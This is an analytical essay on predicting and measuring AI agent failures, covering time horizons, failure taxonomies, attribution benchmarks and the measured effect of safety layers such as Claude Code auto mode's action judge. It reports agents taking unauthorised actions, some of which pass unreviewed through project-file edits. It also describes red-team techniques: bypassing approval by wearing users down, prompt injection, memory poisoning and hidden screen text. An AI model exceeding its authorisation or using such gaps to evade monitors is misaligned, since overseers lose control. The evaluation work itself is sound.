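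This also affects the overall reliability score, because Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score for the third of it that measures predictability. On τ-bench, overall reliability rose from 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.86 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the Brier score accounts for about half of that increase. Removing the effect of accuracy would strengthen their conclusion that reliability has improved little.

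Some gains in calibration are real. Opus 4.5 completed 68.5% of its GAIA runs and had a calibration score of 0.97. An agent with that success rate could not score so high by always claiming certainty. Rabanser and colleagues find that Claude models are generally the best calibrated. AUROC is a safer measure for comparing agents fairly, because a change in the success rate alone doesn't affect it.

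By that measure, progress is uneven. On GAIA, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rank their answers less well than their predecessors, with GPT-5.5 at 0.76 against 0.80 for GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.7 at 0.63 against 0.80 for Opus 4.5. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.15 higher than GPT-5.2, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10 lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. More reasoning may help. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)*, from an earlier edition of the tracker, gives that model 0.75 on τ-bench at a high reasoning setting. Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku*, from the same edition, gives 0.42, meaning the agent was on average slightly more confident when it failed than when it succeeded.

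Small differences here are weak evidence, because τ-bench has only 26 usable tasks and an agent that succeeds four times in five provides only about five tasks' worth of failures to compare with its successes. Faulty answer keys also matter, because an agent that is confident and correct but marked wrong appears overconfident. Dropping the tasks with known errors raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's Brier score from 0.56 to 0.78.

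### Predictors outside the agent

Rabanser and colleagues mention three alternatives to relying on an agent's self-reports: a second model that judges the whole trajectory, a predictor trained on features of past trajectories, and the model's internal probabilities. They used self-reports because companies that sell access to frontier models rarely expose those probabilities, trained predictors need labelled runs from each model, and a judge adds cost and delay. These are good reasons for a benchmark that has to treat 15 models alike. A company that runs one agent on thousands of similar jobs can train a predictor more easily, because it already has a log of jobs and outcomes.

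An assessor is a model trained on such a log to predict whether an agent will succeed on a new task. It can work from the task description alone, so it can make its prediction before the agent starts. However, it learns which tasks failed in the past but not necessarily why, so it may mispredict a new kind of task that resembles an old one only on the surface.

The usual practice of averaging scores over a benchmark has predicted success on individual tasks poorly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) aims to fix this by describing tasks and AI systems on the same scales. It rates each task by how much it demands of various general capabilities, and each system by how much of each capability it has.

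A simple version of the idea comes from educational testing, where the probability of a right answer depends on the difference between ability θ and difficulty d:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − d))).

An agent with ability 4 on a given scale has a 73% chance of succeeding at a level 3 task and a 27% chance at a level 5 task. The demand levels in *General Scales* don't depend on which systems are tested, so a new task can get a level before any system has tried it. In ordinary test statistics, a question's difficulty depends partly on who took the test, so adding stronger models to the sample can change it.

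The branch-cleanup job shows what a profile adds. The job demands very little programming knowledge but a good deal of skill in working out what the user meant. An assessor given only the number and length of the commands, three short ones, would rate it as easy. A programmer who saw a high demand for interpreting ambiguous instructions in the profile would be warned of the risk and could reduce it by naming the branches. But no description written in advance can include the authentication error the agent will meet halfway through.

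### Warnings during the run

Forecasts made during a run can use what has happened so far. A natural tool is a hazard model. The hazard at step t, h(t), is the probability that the event of interest happens at that step, given that it has not happened earlier. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) models it with a logistic regression,

log[h(t)/(1 − h(t))] = α_t + Xβ,

where α_t is a baseline for each step, X describes the agent's circumstances and β gives the weight of each circumstance.

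In a hypothetical run where the hazard of failure is 2% at each step, the chance of failing in the next 20 steps is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. If repeated tool errors triple the odds of failure at each step, the hazard rises to about 5.8% and the 20-step chance to about 70%. A programmer might let the run continue at 33% but treat 70% as a warning and pause it.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency* uses the regression to compare AI models and experimental conditions rather than to give early warning. It follows each agent for up to 20 steps, and the event is the agent's first decision to make a claim, which ends the episode. The circumstances in X are the experimental conditions, which stay fixed for the whole episode. An early-warning system would need inputs that change during the run.

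Which inputs those should be is an open question. Rabanser and colleagues' research agenda lists several candidates, including patterns of tool errors, changes in how often an agent calls its tools, and how much of its context window (the text it can take in at once) it has used. They suggest that such outside signals may work better than self-reports. In their own results, Gemini and many Claude models take far more actions on GAIA's harder questions. An unusually long run could therefore mean that the agent is struggling, but it could equally mean that the agent is handling a hard task well.

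Such a system needs timely warnings as well as a good AUROC. If a warning comes before the agent deletes the branch, the owner can pause the agent, save a copy of the files or ask a person to take over. A later warning can only speed up the repair. It makes sense to check the forecast just before an irreversible action, because a short delay from a false alarm does less harm than losing the branch to a missed failure.

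### Length and the half-life of an agent

The simplest forecast uses only the length of the task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures length by how long the task takes skilled people. It defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. On METR's first suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

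Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation for such numbers. Imagine that a task consists of many small steps, that the agent must get every one right, and that each minute of human working time carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. If that risk is λ per minute, the probability of completing a task of t minutes is

S(t) = e^(−λt).

This has the same form as radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

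To find the horizon T for a success rate p, set e^(−λT) equal to p, which gives T = −ln(p)/λ. The unknown λ cancels when we divide one horizon by another:

T₈₀/T₅₀ = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322.

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for any agent, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Someone who needs 99% reliability from an agent with a one-hour half-life could give it tasks of up to about 52 seconds.

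Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. His curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two, though he compared them only by eye and called for a formal test. He argues that if the model is right, agents are bad at recovering from their mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half and on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant risk of failure would have given about 6%.

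### Where the half-life fails

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR study that Ord analysed, reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord's model predicts a factor of about three, so the 2025 results were already a sign that the model might not fit.

Ord's model fits Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, much less well. On the first version of its task suite, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With the 50% horizon as the half-life, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. For 27-minute tasks, it predicts 94% success, or about one failure in 16, whereas METR estimated 80%, or one failure in five.

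Both of METR's horizons come from a fitted curve,

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls with length. Setting S to 0.8 gives T₈₀/T₅₀ = 4^(−1/β), so a ratio of 0.09 means that β is about 0.58. Compared with Ord's, this curve starts lower on short tasks and falls more slowly on long ones. For a ten-hour task it gives Opus 4.5 about a 40% chance, where the half-life gives 24%.

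The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. Opus 4.5 would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about four minutes according to Ord's formula, but only on tasks of about seven seconds according to METR's curve. Both estimates are doubtful because, according to METR, its dataset is too small to measure horizons confidently even at 95% success. Forecasting still rarer failures requires other methods.

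Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes him as concluding that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that had got through the first hour of a long task would be less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton had reached a similar result by fitting a curve in which the risk can rise or fall with time.

### Easy tasks and hard ones

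Zhao argues that the horizon curve can't support that conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The risk of failure per minute is constant within each task. Across all the tasks, the 50% horizon is about three hours and the 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. Failures on short tasks come mostly from the hard group, and by ten hours nearly all the remaining successes are easy tasks, so the overall risk appears to fall. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

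Zhao proves more generally that whenever the ratio of the two horizons is a quarter or less, as it is for Opus 4.5, a suitable mixture of constant-risk tasks would produce exactly METR's curve. The same curve also fits tasks in which the risk falls as the agent works, and tasks in which it rises. The Opus 4.5 figures therefore rule out a single half-life for the whole suite, but they don't show whether each task has its own.

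If the risk of failure stays at a constant rate λ throughout a task of length t, the chance that two runs both succeed is e^(−2λt), the same as the chance of completing one task twice as long. The two chances are also equal for a mix of tasks with different λ, provided the mix is the same at every length. The horizon at which four runs out of four succeed should therefore be a quarter of the single-run horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which the single-run horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times as long as the four-run horizon. If an agent always passed or always failed each task, the two horizons would be equal.

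Zhao's own estimates for the five frontier models in METR's older data are also evidence against a risk that stays constant or falls during a task. In the revised data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. All of these results assume that a 30-minute task behaves like the first 30 minutes of a longer one, which METR's data can't confirm because no task appears at two lengths. Zhao also accepts another possible explanation, that human time is simply a loose measure of difficulty for an AI. Experiments that vary the length of one task would be needed to distinguish between the two explanations.

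Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's repeated runs of a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A user can therefore predict an agent's success much better from knowing the specific task than from knowing its length, and a trial run in a sandbox can be a better forecast than any curve based on task length.

Splitting up a long job helps less if the agent tends to fail the same part repeatedly. An agent with a four-hour half-life has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour job. If the programmer divides the job into four one-hour parts, checks each one and lets the agent retry a failed part once, Ord's model puts the chance at about 90%. That figure assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If the agent fails the same part every time, the programmer should take over that part after the first failure.

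METR's tasks also lack some of the difficulties of most real jobs. A program can score all of them automatically, they involve no other agents, and they set few limits on resources. METR's researchers noticed that agents struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information, and human working time doesn't measure either difficulty.

Confidence scores, demand profiles and time horizons all forecast whether a task will fail, but not how. A 20% chance of failure might mean a 20% chance that the agent gives up and asks for help, or a 20% chance that it deletes a colleague's work. The programmer deciding whether to give the agent access to the shared server needs to know which kind of failure to expect.

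## Can the kinds of failure be listed in advance?

A programmer who can't predict which job will fail can still work from a list of failure modes and prepare a test, a permission rule or a backup for each. Researchers call such a list a failure taxonomy when it sorts the modes into categories. A list's usefulness depends on how many of the agent's future failures it covers, which nobody can check when they write it.

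### Building a list from recorded runs

Many taxonomies start from traces, the logs of what agents did and wrote. Researchers read the traces, briefly describe what went wrong in each, and merge similar descriptions until further traces add no new kinds of failure. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, used this method to identify 20 failure modes in more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. Software first tagged the events it could recognise, such as an agent submitting its work before another had replied. The researchers then wrote and merged their own labels, and checked the important ones against records of what each agent had done. They needed this check to distinguish an agent that lacked a document from one that had never asked for it.

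A list used to count failures needs to cover all the failures that occur. The categories should not overlap, or the totals will depend on which label an annotator prefers. Two people who read the same run should also choose the same label. Adding an "other" category easily makes the coverage complete, but a programmer cannot prepare for a failure described only as "other".

### Do two people choose the same label?

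Suppose two annotators read 100 failed runs and mark those in which the agent exceeded its authority. They both mark 20 runs and both leave 60 unmarked, and each marks ten that the other does not. They agree on 80% of the runs, which sounds good. But each of them marked 30% of the runs, and two people who did that at random would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved,

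κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52,

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when failures are rare. If two annotators each mark five of 100 runs as password leaks and share only one of those runs, they still agree on 92 of the 100, but kappa is only 0.16.

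The best-known taxonomy for teams of agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues (2025). It has 14 modes in three categories: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a kappa of 0.88, which is high, but so few traces give little information about the rarer modes. An earlier version of the study, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, covered five systems and more than 150 tasks and listed 18 modes in four categories. The number of modes therefore depends partly on how finely analysts divide the failures.

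Other studies have found less agreement. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), experts judged whether teams of agents had grounded their work in confirmed information, and their agreement was 0.40 on a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Agreement improves with discussion. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which covers language models' failures in general, two annotators agreed on 71% of cases in one set and 50% in another before they discussed the definitions, and on 88% afterwards. Figures measured after such a discussion apply to trained annotators, and a newcomer with only the written definitions might do much worse.

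### Finding the mistake in a long run

To classify a failure properly, annotators must first find the mistake that caused it, a step researchers call failure attribution. An agent may make several mistakes in one run, and not all of them matter. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. To identify it, annotators have to imagine how the corrected run would have continued, and they may disagree.

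The Who&When dataset contains 184 annotated failures from 127 teams of agents that tried to answer real-world questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours annotating the failures, nearly half an hour for each, and were at first unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o could identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. When it received the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5% of cases. When it read the log step by step and stopped at the first mistake it noticed, it found the decisive step in 14.2%. Both figures are averages over different types of team and over tests in which GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the team's question. Random guessing, averaged over the same types of team, would find the agent in about 21% of cases and the step in about 12%, so the model was hardly better than chance at finding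 the step.

In one hand-built team, all three methods tested correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though many of the individual verdicts were wrong. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to repair first.

Newer methods score higher. *FALAT* (2026) searches through the dependencies between steps. In runs by automatically generated teams, it finds the decisive step 46.0% of the time and the responsible agent 68.0% of the time. For hand-built teams, the figures are 29.1% and 73.0%. A newer model alone makes less difference. In *ReCast* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna read logs step by step and found the faulty step in 16% to 32% of cases, depending on the set of runs.

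Much higher scores are suspect. Annotation is slow, so some benchmarks insert errors into runs at known steps. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined one such benchmark, Who&When Pro, by training a simple classifier that scores each step using only the words in that step. In the runs of an agent that plays text games, the classifier found the inserted error in all 311 cases, whereas GPT-4.1 found 58.8%. Because the classifier could not compare a step with earlier ones, it must have recognised the inserted errors by their wording.

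Language models trained on the same benchmark scored 99.7% or more, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the faulty step. The models had learnt to rely on where the agent's reasoning stopped. On another benchmark, a word classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of those that agents had made on their own. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the agents' own. A developer choosing an attribution tool should therefore check how it performs on natural failures.

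### Old lists in new settings

Cemri and colleagues built the MAST failure taxonomy from teams of agents that share a workspace and a coordinator. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared it with their own 20 failure modes, which come from agents that serve different parties and can't see each other's files. Five of the 20 occur in both settings, and seven have no counterpart in MAST. In one of those seven, an agent reports that a document is unavailable without contacting the agent that has it.

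The remaining eight have a partial counterpart in MAST. Six are more acute forms of a MAST mode, and two change meaning when the agents have different clients. For example, an agent working with colleagues fails if it withholds information, but an agent in a negotiation may fail by revealing it, as when a seller's agent tells the buyer the lowest price its client would accept. Shekkizhar and colleagues warn that their automatic tagging may have missed other failures, and they make claims only about which failures occur, not how often.

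Counts are hard to compare across taxonomies because researchers draw the boundaries between kinds of failure differently. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) used 3,211 failed runs to build another taxonomy, which covers communication problems such as a group suppressing a correct minority answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three failures of agent teams and matches them to MAST, but one, in which the agents drifted towards a midpoint, did not fit any single mode cleanly. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) audited 50 failed runs on website tasks and found the labels for 37 too coarse to support a claim about how common each kind of failure is.

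### Two companies' lists

In April 2025, Microsoft's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published a taxonomy of agents' failure modes. It was largely a forecast, based on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling with other companies and some early experience. The team then tested working agents for 12 months, and Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) compares the forecast with the results.

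The forecast got some important things right. The original list included the failure that testers exploited most consistently, which was bypassing human approval, for example by wearing people down with requests. It also included prompt injection through outside content and the planting of false memories, both of which turned out to be frequent.

Even so, Microsoft had to add seven categories. One covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, which attackers can mislead with text too small for people to read. The first list had nothing much like it. Another, goal hijacking, is closer to a refinement. It covers attacks that redirect an agent's goal without taking over the agent completely, which the first list had not clearly separated from agent compromise. The update describes frequencies in words such as "very high", so readers can't work out what share of successful attacks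 the original list covered.

The chip-maker NVIDIA reports a more consistent pattern in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*. Its red team spent six months testing agents that ranged from coding tools to always-on assistants. When the team could exploit an agent, it typically found the same four weaknesses: no control over who could use the agent, tools that could run arbitrary code, no limit on outgoing network connections, and passwords or keys stored in plain text within the agent's reach.

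These are weaknesses in an agent's surroundings, and most are familiar from ordinary software security, so they are easier to list than the ways an agent might misinterpret a request. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the result because it recommends its own sandbox, OpenShell, as one of the remedies. Testers also tend to try what worked last time, which could make the same weaknesses appear more dominant than they are.

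### How many kinds are still unseen?

The failures a developer has already recorded contain some information about those still to come. Suppose the developer of a coding agent has sorted 200 failures into kinds, and 12 of the kinds have occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

f₁/N = 12/200 = 6%,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and N the number of failures. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. As *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts, it came from his work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre.

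To see why it works, pick one of the 200 failures at random and compare it with the other 199. Its kind is new to them only if it occurred once in the whole collection, and the chance of picking such a failure is 12 in 200. More formally, if kind k makes up a share p_k of all failures, the expected value of f₁/N is

Σ p_k(1 − p_k)^(N−1),

which is also the expected chance that a failure is of a new kind when N − 1 others have come before it.

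The 6% is the combined probability of all the unseen kinds, which could number ten or a thousand. Ecologists face the same problem when they count species, and one of their formulas, f₁²/(2f₂), gives a rough minimum for the number of kinds still unseen, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice. If eight kinds had occurred twice, the minimum would be about 12²/(2 × 8) = 9. Neither formula measures how much damage the unseen kinds would do.

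Two hundred failures are also a small sample. The number of kinds seen once would typically vary by three or four from one such sample to the next, so the estimate could easily have been 4% or 8%. A firm guarantee is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a result that holds for any mix of kinds: with probability 1 − γ, the error is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N).

With 200 failures and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 36 percentage points, so the true chance could be as high as 42%. Guaranteeing a margin of no more than five points would take over 10,000 failures.

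In fuzzing, software testers feed a program large numbers of random inputs. They use the Good-Turing method to estimate the chance that the next input will trigger behaviour they haven't seen. Fuzzing suits this method because testers can run millions of inputs on a program that stays the same.

The formula assumes that failures are independent and come from one unchanging source. Agents fit these assumptions less well, because developers replace models every few months and give agents new tasks. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing teams of agents, reports that each model has its own pattern of failures, so the 200 failures of an old model may be a poor guide to how its successor will fail. Attackers also break the assumptions when they look for weaknesses that nobody has listed.

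Fixing known kinds of failure makes the agent safer but raises the share of remaining failures that are of unseen kinds. If the fixed kinds made up half of all failures, that share rises from 6% to 12%. The estimate is most useful for one version of an agent that does a steady stream of similar jobs, so the developer should start a new count after every major change.

### Measuring the surprises

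A more direct test is to fix a list on a certain date and see how many later incidents fall outside it. The result could be called a surprise rate:

surprise rate = later incidents outside the list ÷ all later incidents.

This is a proposal, not an established metric. Unlike the Good-Turing estimate, it doesn't assume that the future resembles the past, so it would include the effects of new models, tasks and attacks. Its drawback is that nobody can calculate it until the incidents have happened.

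It would also be easy to manipulate. Imagine that 40 incidents occur in the year after three developers publish their lists, with these invented results:

| List fixed beforehand | Typical entry | Incidents outside the list | Surprise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 specific modes | Deletes a shared branch when asked to tidy up | 16 | 40% |
| 6 broad categories | Destroys data | 6 | 15% |
| 1 catch-all | Acts against the user's wishes | 0 | 0% |

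The third developer's list gets a perfect score but is useless, because nobody could write a test or a permission rule from it. The Good-Turing estimate has the same weakness, since broader categories can lower it. If the developer with 200 failures merged the 12 kinds seen once into three broader kinds of four failures each, the estimate would fall from 6% to zero.

How many failure modes count as new depends heavily on the matching rule. Of the 20 modes of Shekkizhar and colleagues, 35% are new if a partial counterpart in MAST is enough for a mode to count as known, and 75% are new if only a full match is enough. These percentages are shares of kinds of failure, not of incidents, but a looser or stricter rule would affect a surprise rate in the same way.

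One safeguard would be to require that every entry be published with a concrete test or control. An incident would then count as foreseen only if that test would have revealed the problem or that control would have applied to it. After an incident, almost anyone can find an old category that seems to fit, so people who had no part in writing the list should match incidents to entries and report their agreement as a kappa score. A list of 5,000 failure modes might leave few surprises, but it would be too long for any developer to test in full.

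The measure also needs a representative sample of incidents. Dramatic incidents, such as those in 2026 in which agents accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, become public more readily than minor ones, such as the deletion of a branch that somebody then restores. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) recommends structured, anonymous incident reports like those in aviation, which could supply such a sample.

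The same document notes that engineers often prefer a system that fails in known ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. A surprise rate would let them compare systems on that basis. Suppose one agent fails in 3% of its jobs and a tenth of those failures are surprises, while another fails in 2% of its jobs and half of those failures are surprises. The second agent fails less often, but it has surprise failures in 1% of its jobs, compared with 0.3% for the first.

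Only layers that don't depend on the list can protect against those unforeseen failures. A limit on outgoing connections, for example, can keep a password from leaving the network even if the attacker used a trick nobody had listed.

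## How is the effect of a single layer measured?

A developer who adds a limit on outgoing connections, or any other layer, wants to know how much harm it prevents. The most direct way to find out is to run the same tasks with and without the layer and compare how often they end in harm:

risk reduction = harm rate without the layer ÷ harm rate with the layer.

Suppose a coding agent does damage in 20 of 100 cleanup jobs, but in only 5 of the same jobs when an LLM judge reviews its commands. The judge has reduced the risk by a factor of four. A factor of 1 means the layer makes no difference, and a factor below 1 means it increases the risk.

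The factor depends on the agent as well as the layer. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, gave two models the same 682 coding tasks and let every command run. One model did harm in 19.7% of the tasks and the other in 52.7%, so a layer has much more harm to prevent with the second model. The factor is hard to estimate if harm is very rare even without the layer.

### Changing one thing at a time

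An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system and leaves everything else unchanged. Keeping everything else unchanged can be difficult. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences against memory poisoning, an attack that plants false information for an agent to store and later retrieve as fact. It first reported that one defence, a filter on retrieved memories, lowered the agent's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. But the filtered runs had used a different language model from the unfiltered ones, and the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. With the same model throughout, the filter had no detectable effect on accuracy.

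It also helps to compare the runs task by task and count only the tasks whose outcome changes when the layer is added, since the others show no difference between the runs. In Bhowmik's corrected runs, four right answers became wrong with the filter and six wrong answers became right. If the filter had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as six to four would occur 75% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

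Some outcomes change even when the layer does nothing, because agents vary from run to run. Two of the four defences never blocked anything, yet on one conversation the agent's accuracy was 6 points higher with one of them and 9 points higher with the other. Someone who had tested only that conversation might have wrongly concluded that both defences improved the agent.

An ablation can also show which part of a layer produces its effect. Wu and colleagues built an approval system called Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox, shows an LLM judge what the command did, and undoes the changes if the judge rejects them. They tested it on 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so any block on a twin's command is a false alarm.

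| What the judge could read | Tasks ending in harm | Risk reduction | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 71.6% | – | – |
| The command and the full dialogue | 17.6% | 4 | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 18 | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 9 | 1.0% |

A layer's risk reduction means little without its false-alarm rate, since a layer that blocks everything prevents all harm. Of the additions, predicted effects reduced risk the most, but the judge that relied on them also blocked most of the safe twins. The judge that saw the real effects blocked only one in a hundred of them.

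Caper reduced harm by a factor of nine on tasks that Wu and colleagues designed around the weakness it addresses. On the other 682 tasks, which come from another team's benchmark, harm fell from 19.7% to 6.7%, a factor of about three. Each system attempted each task only once.

### Blocked actions and prevented harm

A layer cuts risk by a factor of one divided by its miss rate if every harmful action passes through it and every block prevents the harm for good. Under those conditions, a judge that missed 20% of harmful actions would cut the risk fivefold. But agents keep working after a block. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a command for updating a database would also have deleted three tables. After Caper blocked it, the agent made a backup and ran only the update. In another run, the agent might have deleted the tables with a different command, and the log would still show a successful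 block.

TS-Guard, a guard model in the same tests, blocked the harmful command in 9% of the 102 dangerous tasks and the harmless command in 9% of the twins. With TS-Guard in place, 94% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 72% when nothing reviewed the commands, so its risk reduction on these tasks was below 1.

A layer can also detect the harm too late. YoloFS, another system in the comparison, lets a command run, shows the agent which files changed and leaves the agent to undo the damage. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. On the larger benchmark, however, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS than with no approval step (21.2% against 19.7%). Wu and colleagues explain that nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it.

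Some layers are not designed to block anything. The input filter in Claude Code only adds a warning to suspicious text, so counting what it blocks would not capture its effect. An ablation could measure that effect by comparing how often agents obey hidden instructions with and without the warnings.

### Auto mode and its figures

That filter is one of the two layers in auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which automatic checks replace most approval prompts. The other is the LLM judge that reviews proposed actions. Auto mode became the default on several subscription plans in August 2026. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a later release extended it to every plan.

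The judge works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a quick yes or no, following an instruction to block if in doubt. Only the actions it flags go on to the second stage, where the model rereads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. If the judge still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block.

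Anthropic tested the judge on three sets of actions in March 2026:

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real requests from employees' sessions | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The synthetic leaks were generated attempts to send sensitive data outside, and many were disguised. They were probably easier to catch because sending a password file to an unknown address looks wrong whatever the user asked for. To catch an overeager action, the judge has to work out how much the user permitted, and most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes at this step.

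The 52 overeager actions are a small sample, and they all came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, and a judge may well overlook the same things that people do. The true miss rate could therefore be higher than 17%.

Anthropic also varied what the judge could read. Adding the agent's own messages and the tool results made the judge worse at spotting overeager actions. The judge had its lowest miss rate when the user's messages were removed and it saw only the agent's actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

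### A hundred harmful actions in a million

Whether a 0.4% false-positive rate and a 17% miss rate are good depends on the base rate, meaning how common harmful actions are. If 100 actions in a million are harmful, the judge catches about 83 and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or about 4,000, so only about one block in 49 stops a harmful action. If harmful actions were ten times as common, it would be about one in six.

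On its own, the first stage would catch about 93 of the 100 harmful actions but block 85,000 harmless ones. Adding the second stage lets ten more harmful actions through but avoids 81,000 false alarms, roughly 8,000 for each extra miss. If a harmful action does €2,000 of damage on average, the second stage is worthwhile when a false alarm costs more than about 25 cents. In auto mode a false alarm usually leads to one retry, so its cost depends on the model fees for that retry and the value of the time anyone spends waiting.

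False alarms also make the number of refusals hard to interpret. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one refusal. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product site, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, and takes this as evidence that the judge is useful. It may be, but false alarms alone could produce that figure.

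### Actions that never reach the judge

A layer cannot catch an action that bypasses it. Coverage is the share of harmful actions that a layer gets to examine. If coverage is c and the layer misses a share m of the actions it examines, then

overall miss rate = (1 − c) + c × m.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up old branches or cancelling old jobs. The user's aim was clear in each request, but some possible targets were off limits. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised.

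Of the 142 unauthorised actions, 51 never reached the judge because they were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. The test projects kept their lists of jobs and stored items in ordinary files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing an item, it got the same result by editing the list, without trying to evade the judge.

With coverage of 64%, even a perfect judge would leave an overall miss rate of 36% and could reduce unauthorised actions by a factor of at most 2.8. On these requests, auto mode's judge let through 70% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed, so the overall miss rate was 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.70, or 81%. In the branch-cleanup tasks, 17 of 22 unauthorised actions went through.

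The judge blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it reviewed and 32% of the authorised ones, so its verdicts did not distinguish between the two. Agents often retried blocked commands, which inflates the false alarm count, but the result is still poor. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their miss rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which made the requests hard to judge. They tested the judge as it was in April 2026.

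An ablation also tested the same model on the same 128 requests with and without auto mode. The model completed 42 requests safely with auto mode and 38 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. These counts also don't give a harm rate, because a request doesn't count as safely completed if a false alarm stops the agent from finishing it.

Anthropic exempts edits within the project because checking each one would slow down routine work, and because programmers can review and reverse them through version control. This exemption is reasonable for source code but less so for a file that determines which jobs keep running. Wider coverage can also block more legitimate actions. In *Parallax* (2026), a study of another layered defence, extending a classifier to every type of action raised the number of legitimate actions blocked from 0 to 18 out of 50. In 14 of the 18 cases, a classifier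 trained to recognise prompt injections in text misclassified an ordinary action, such as writing a file or sending an email.

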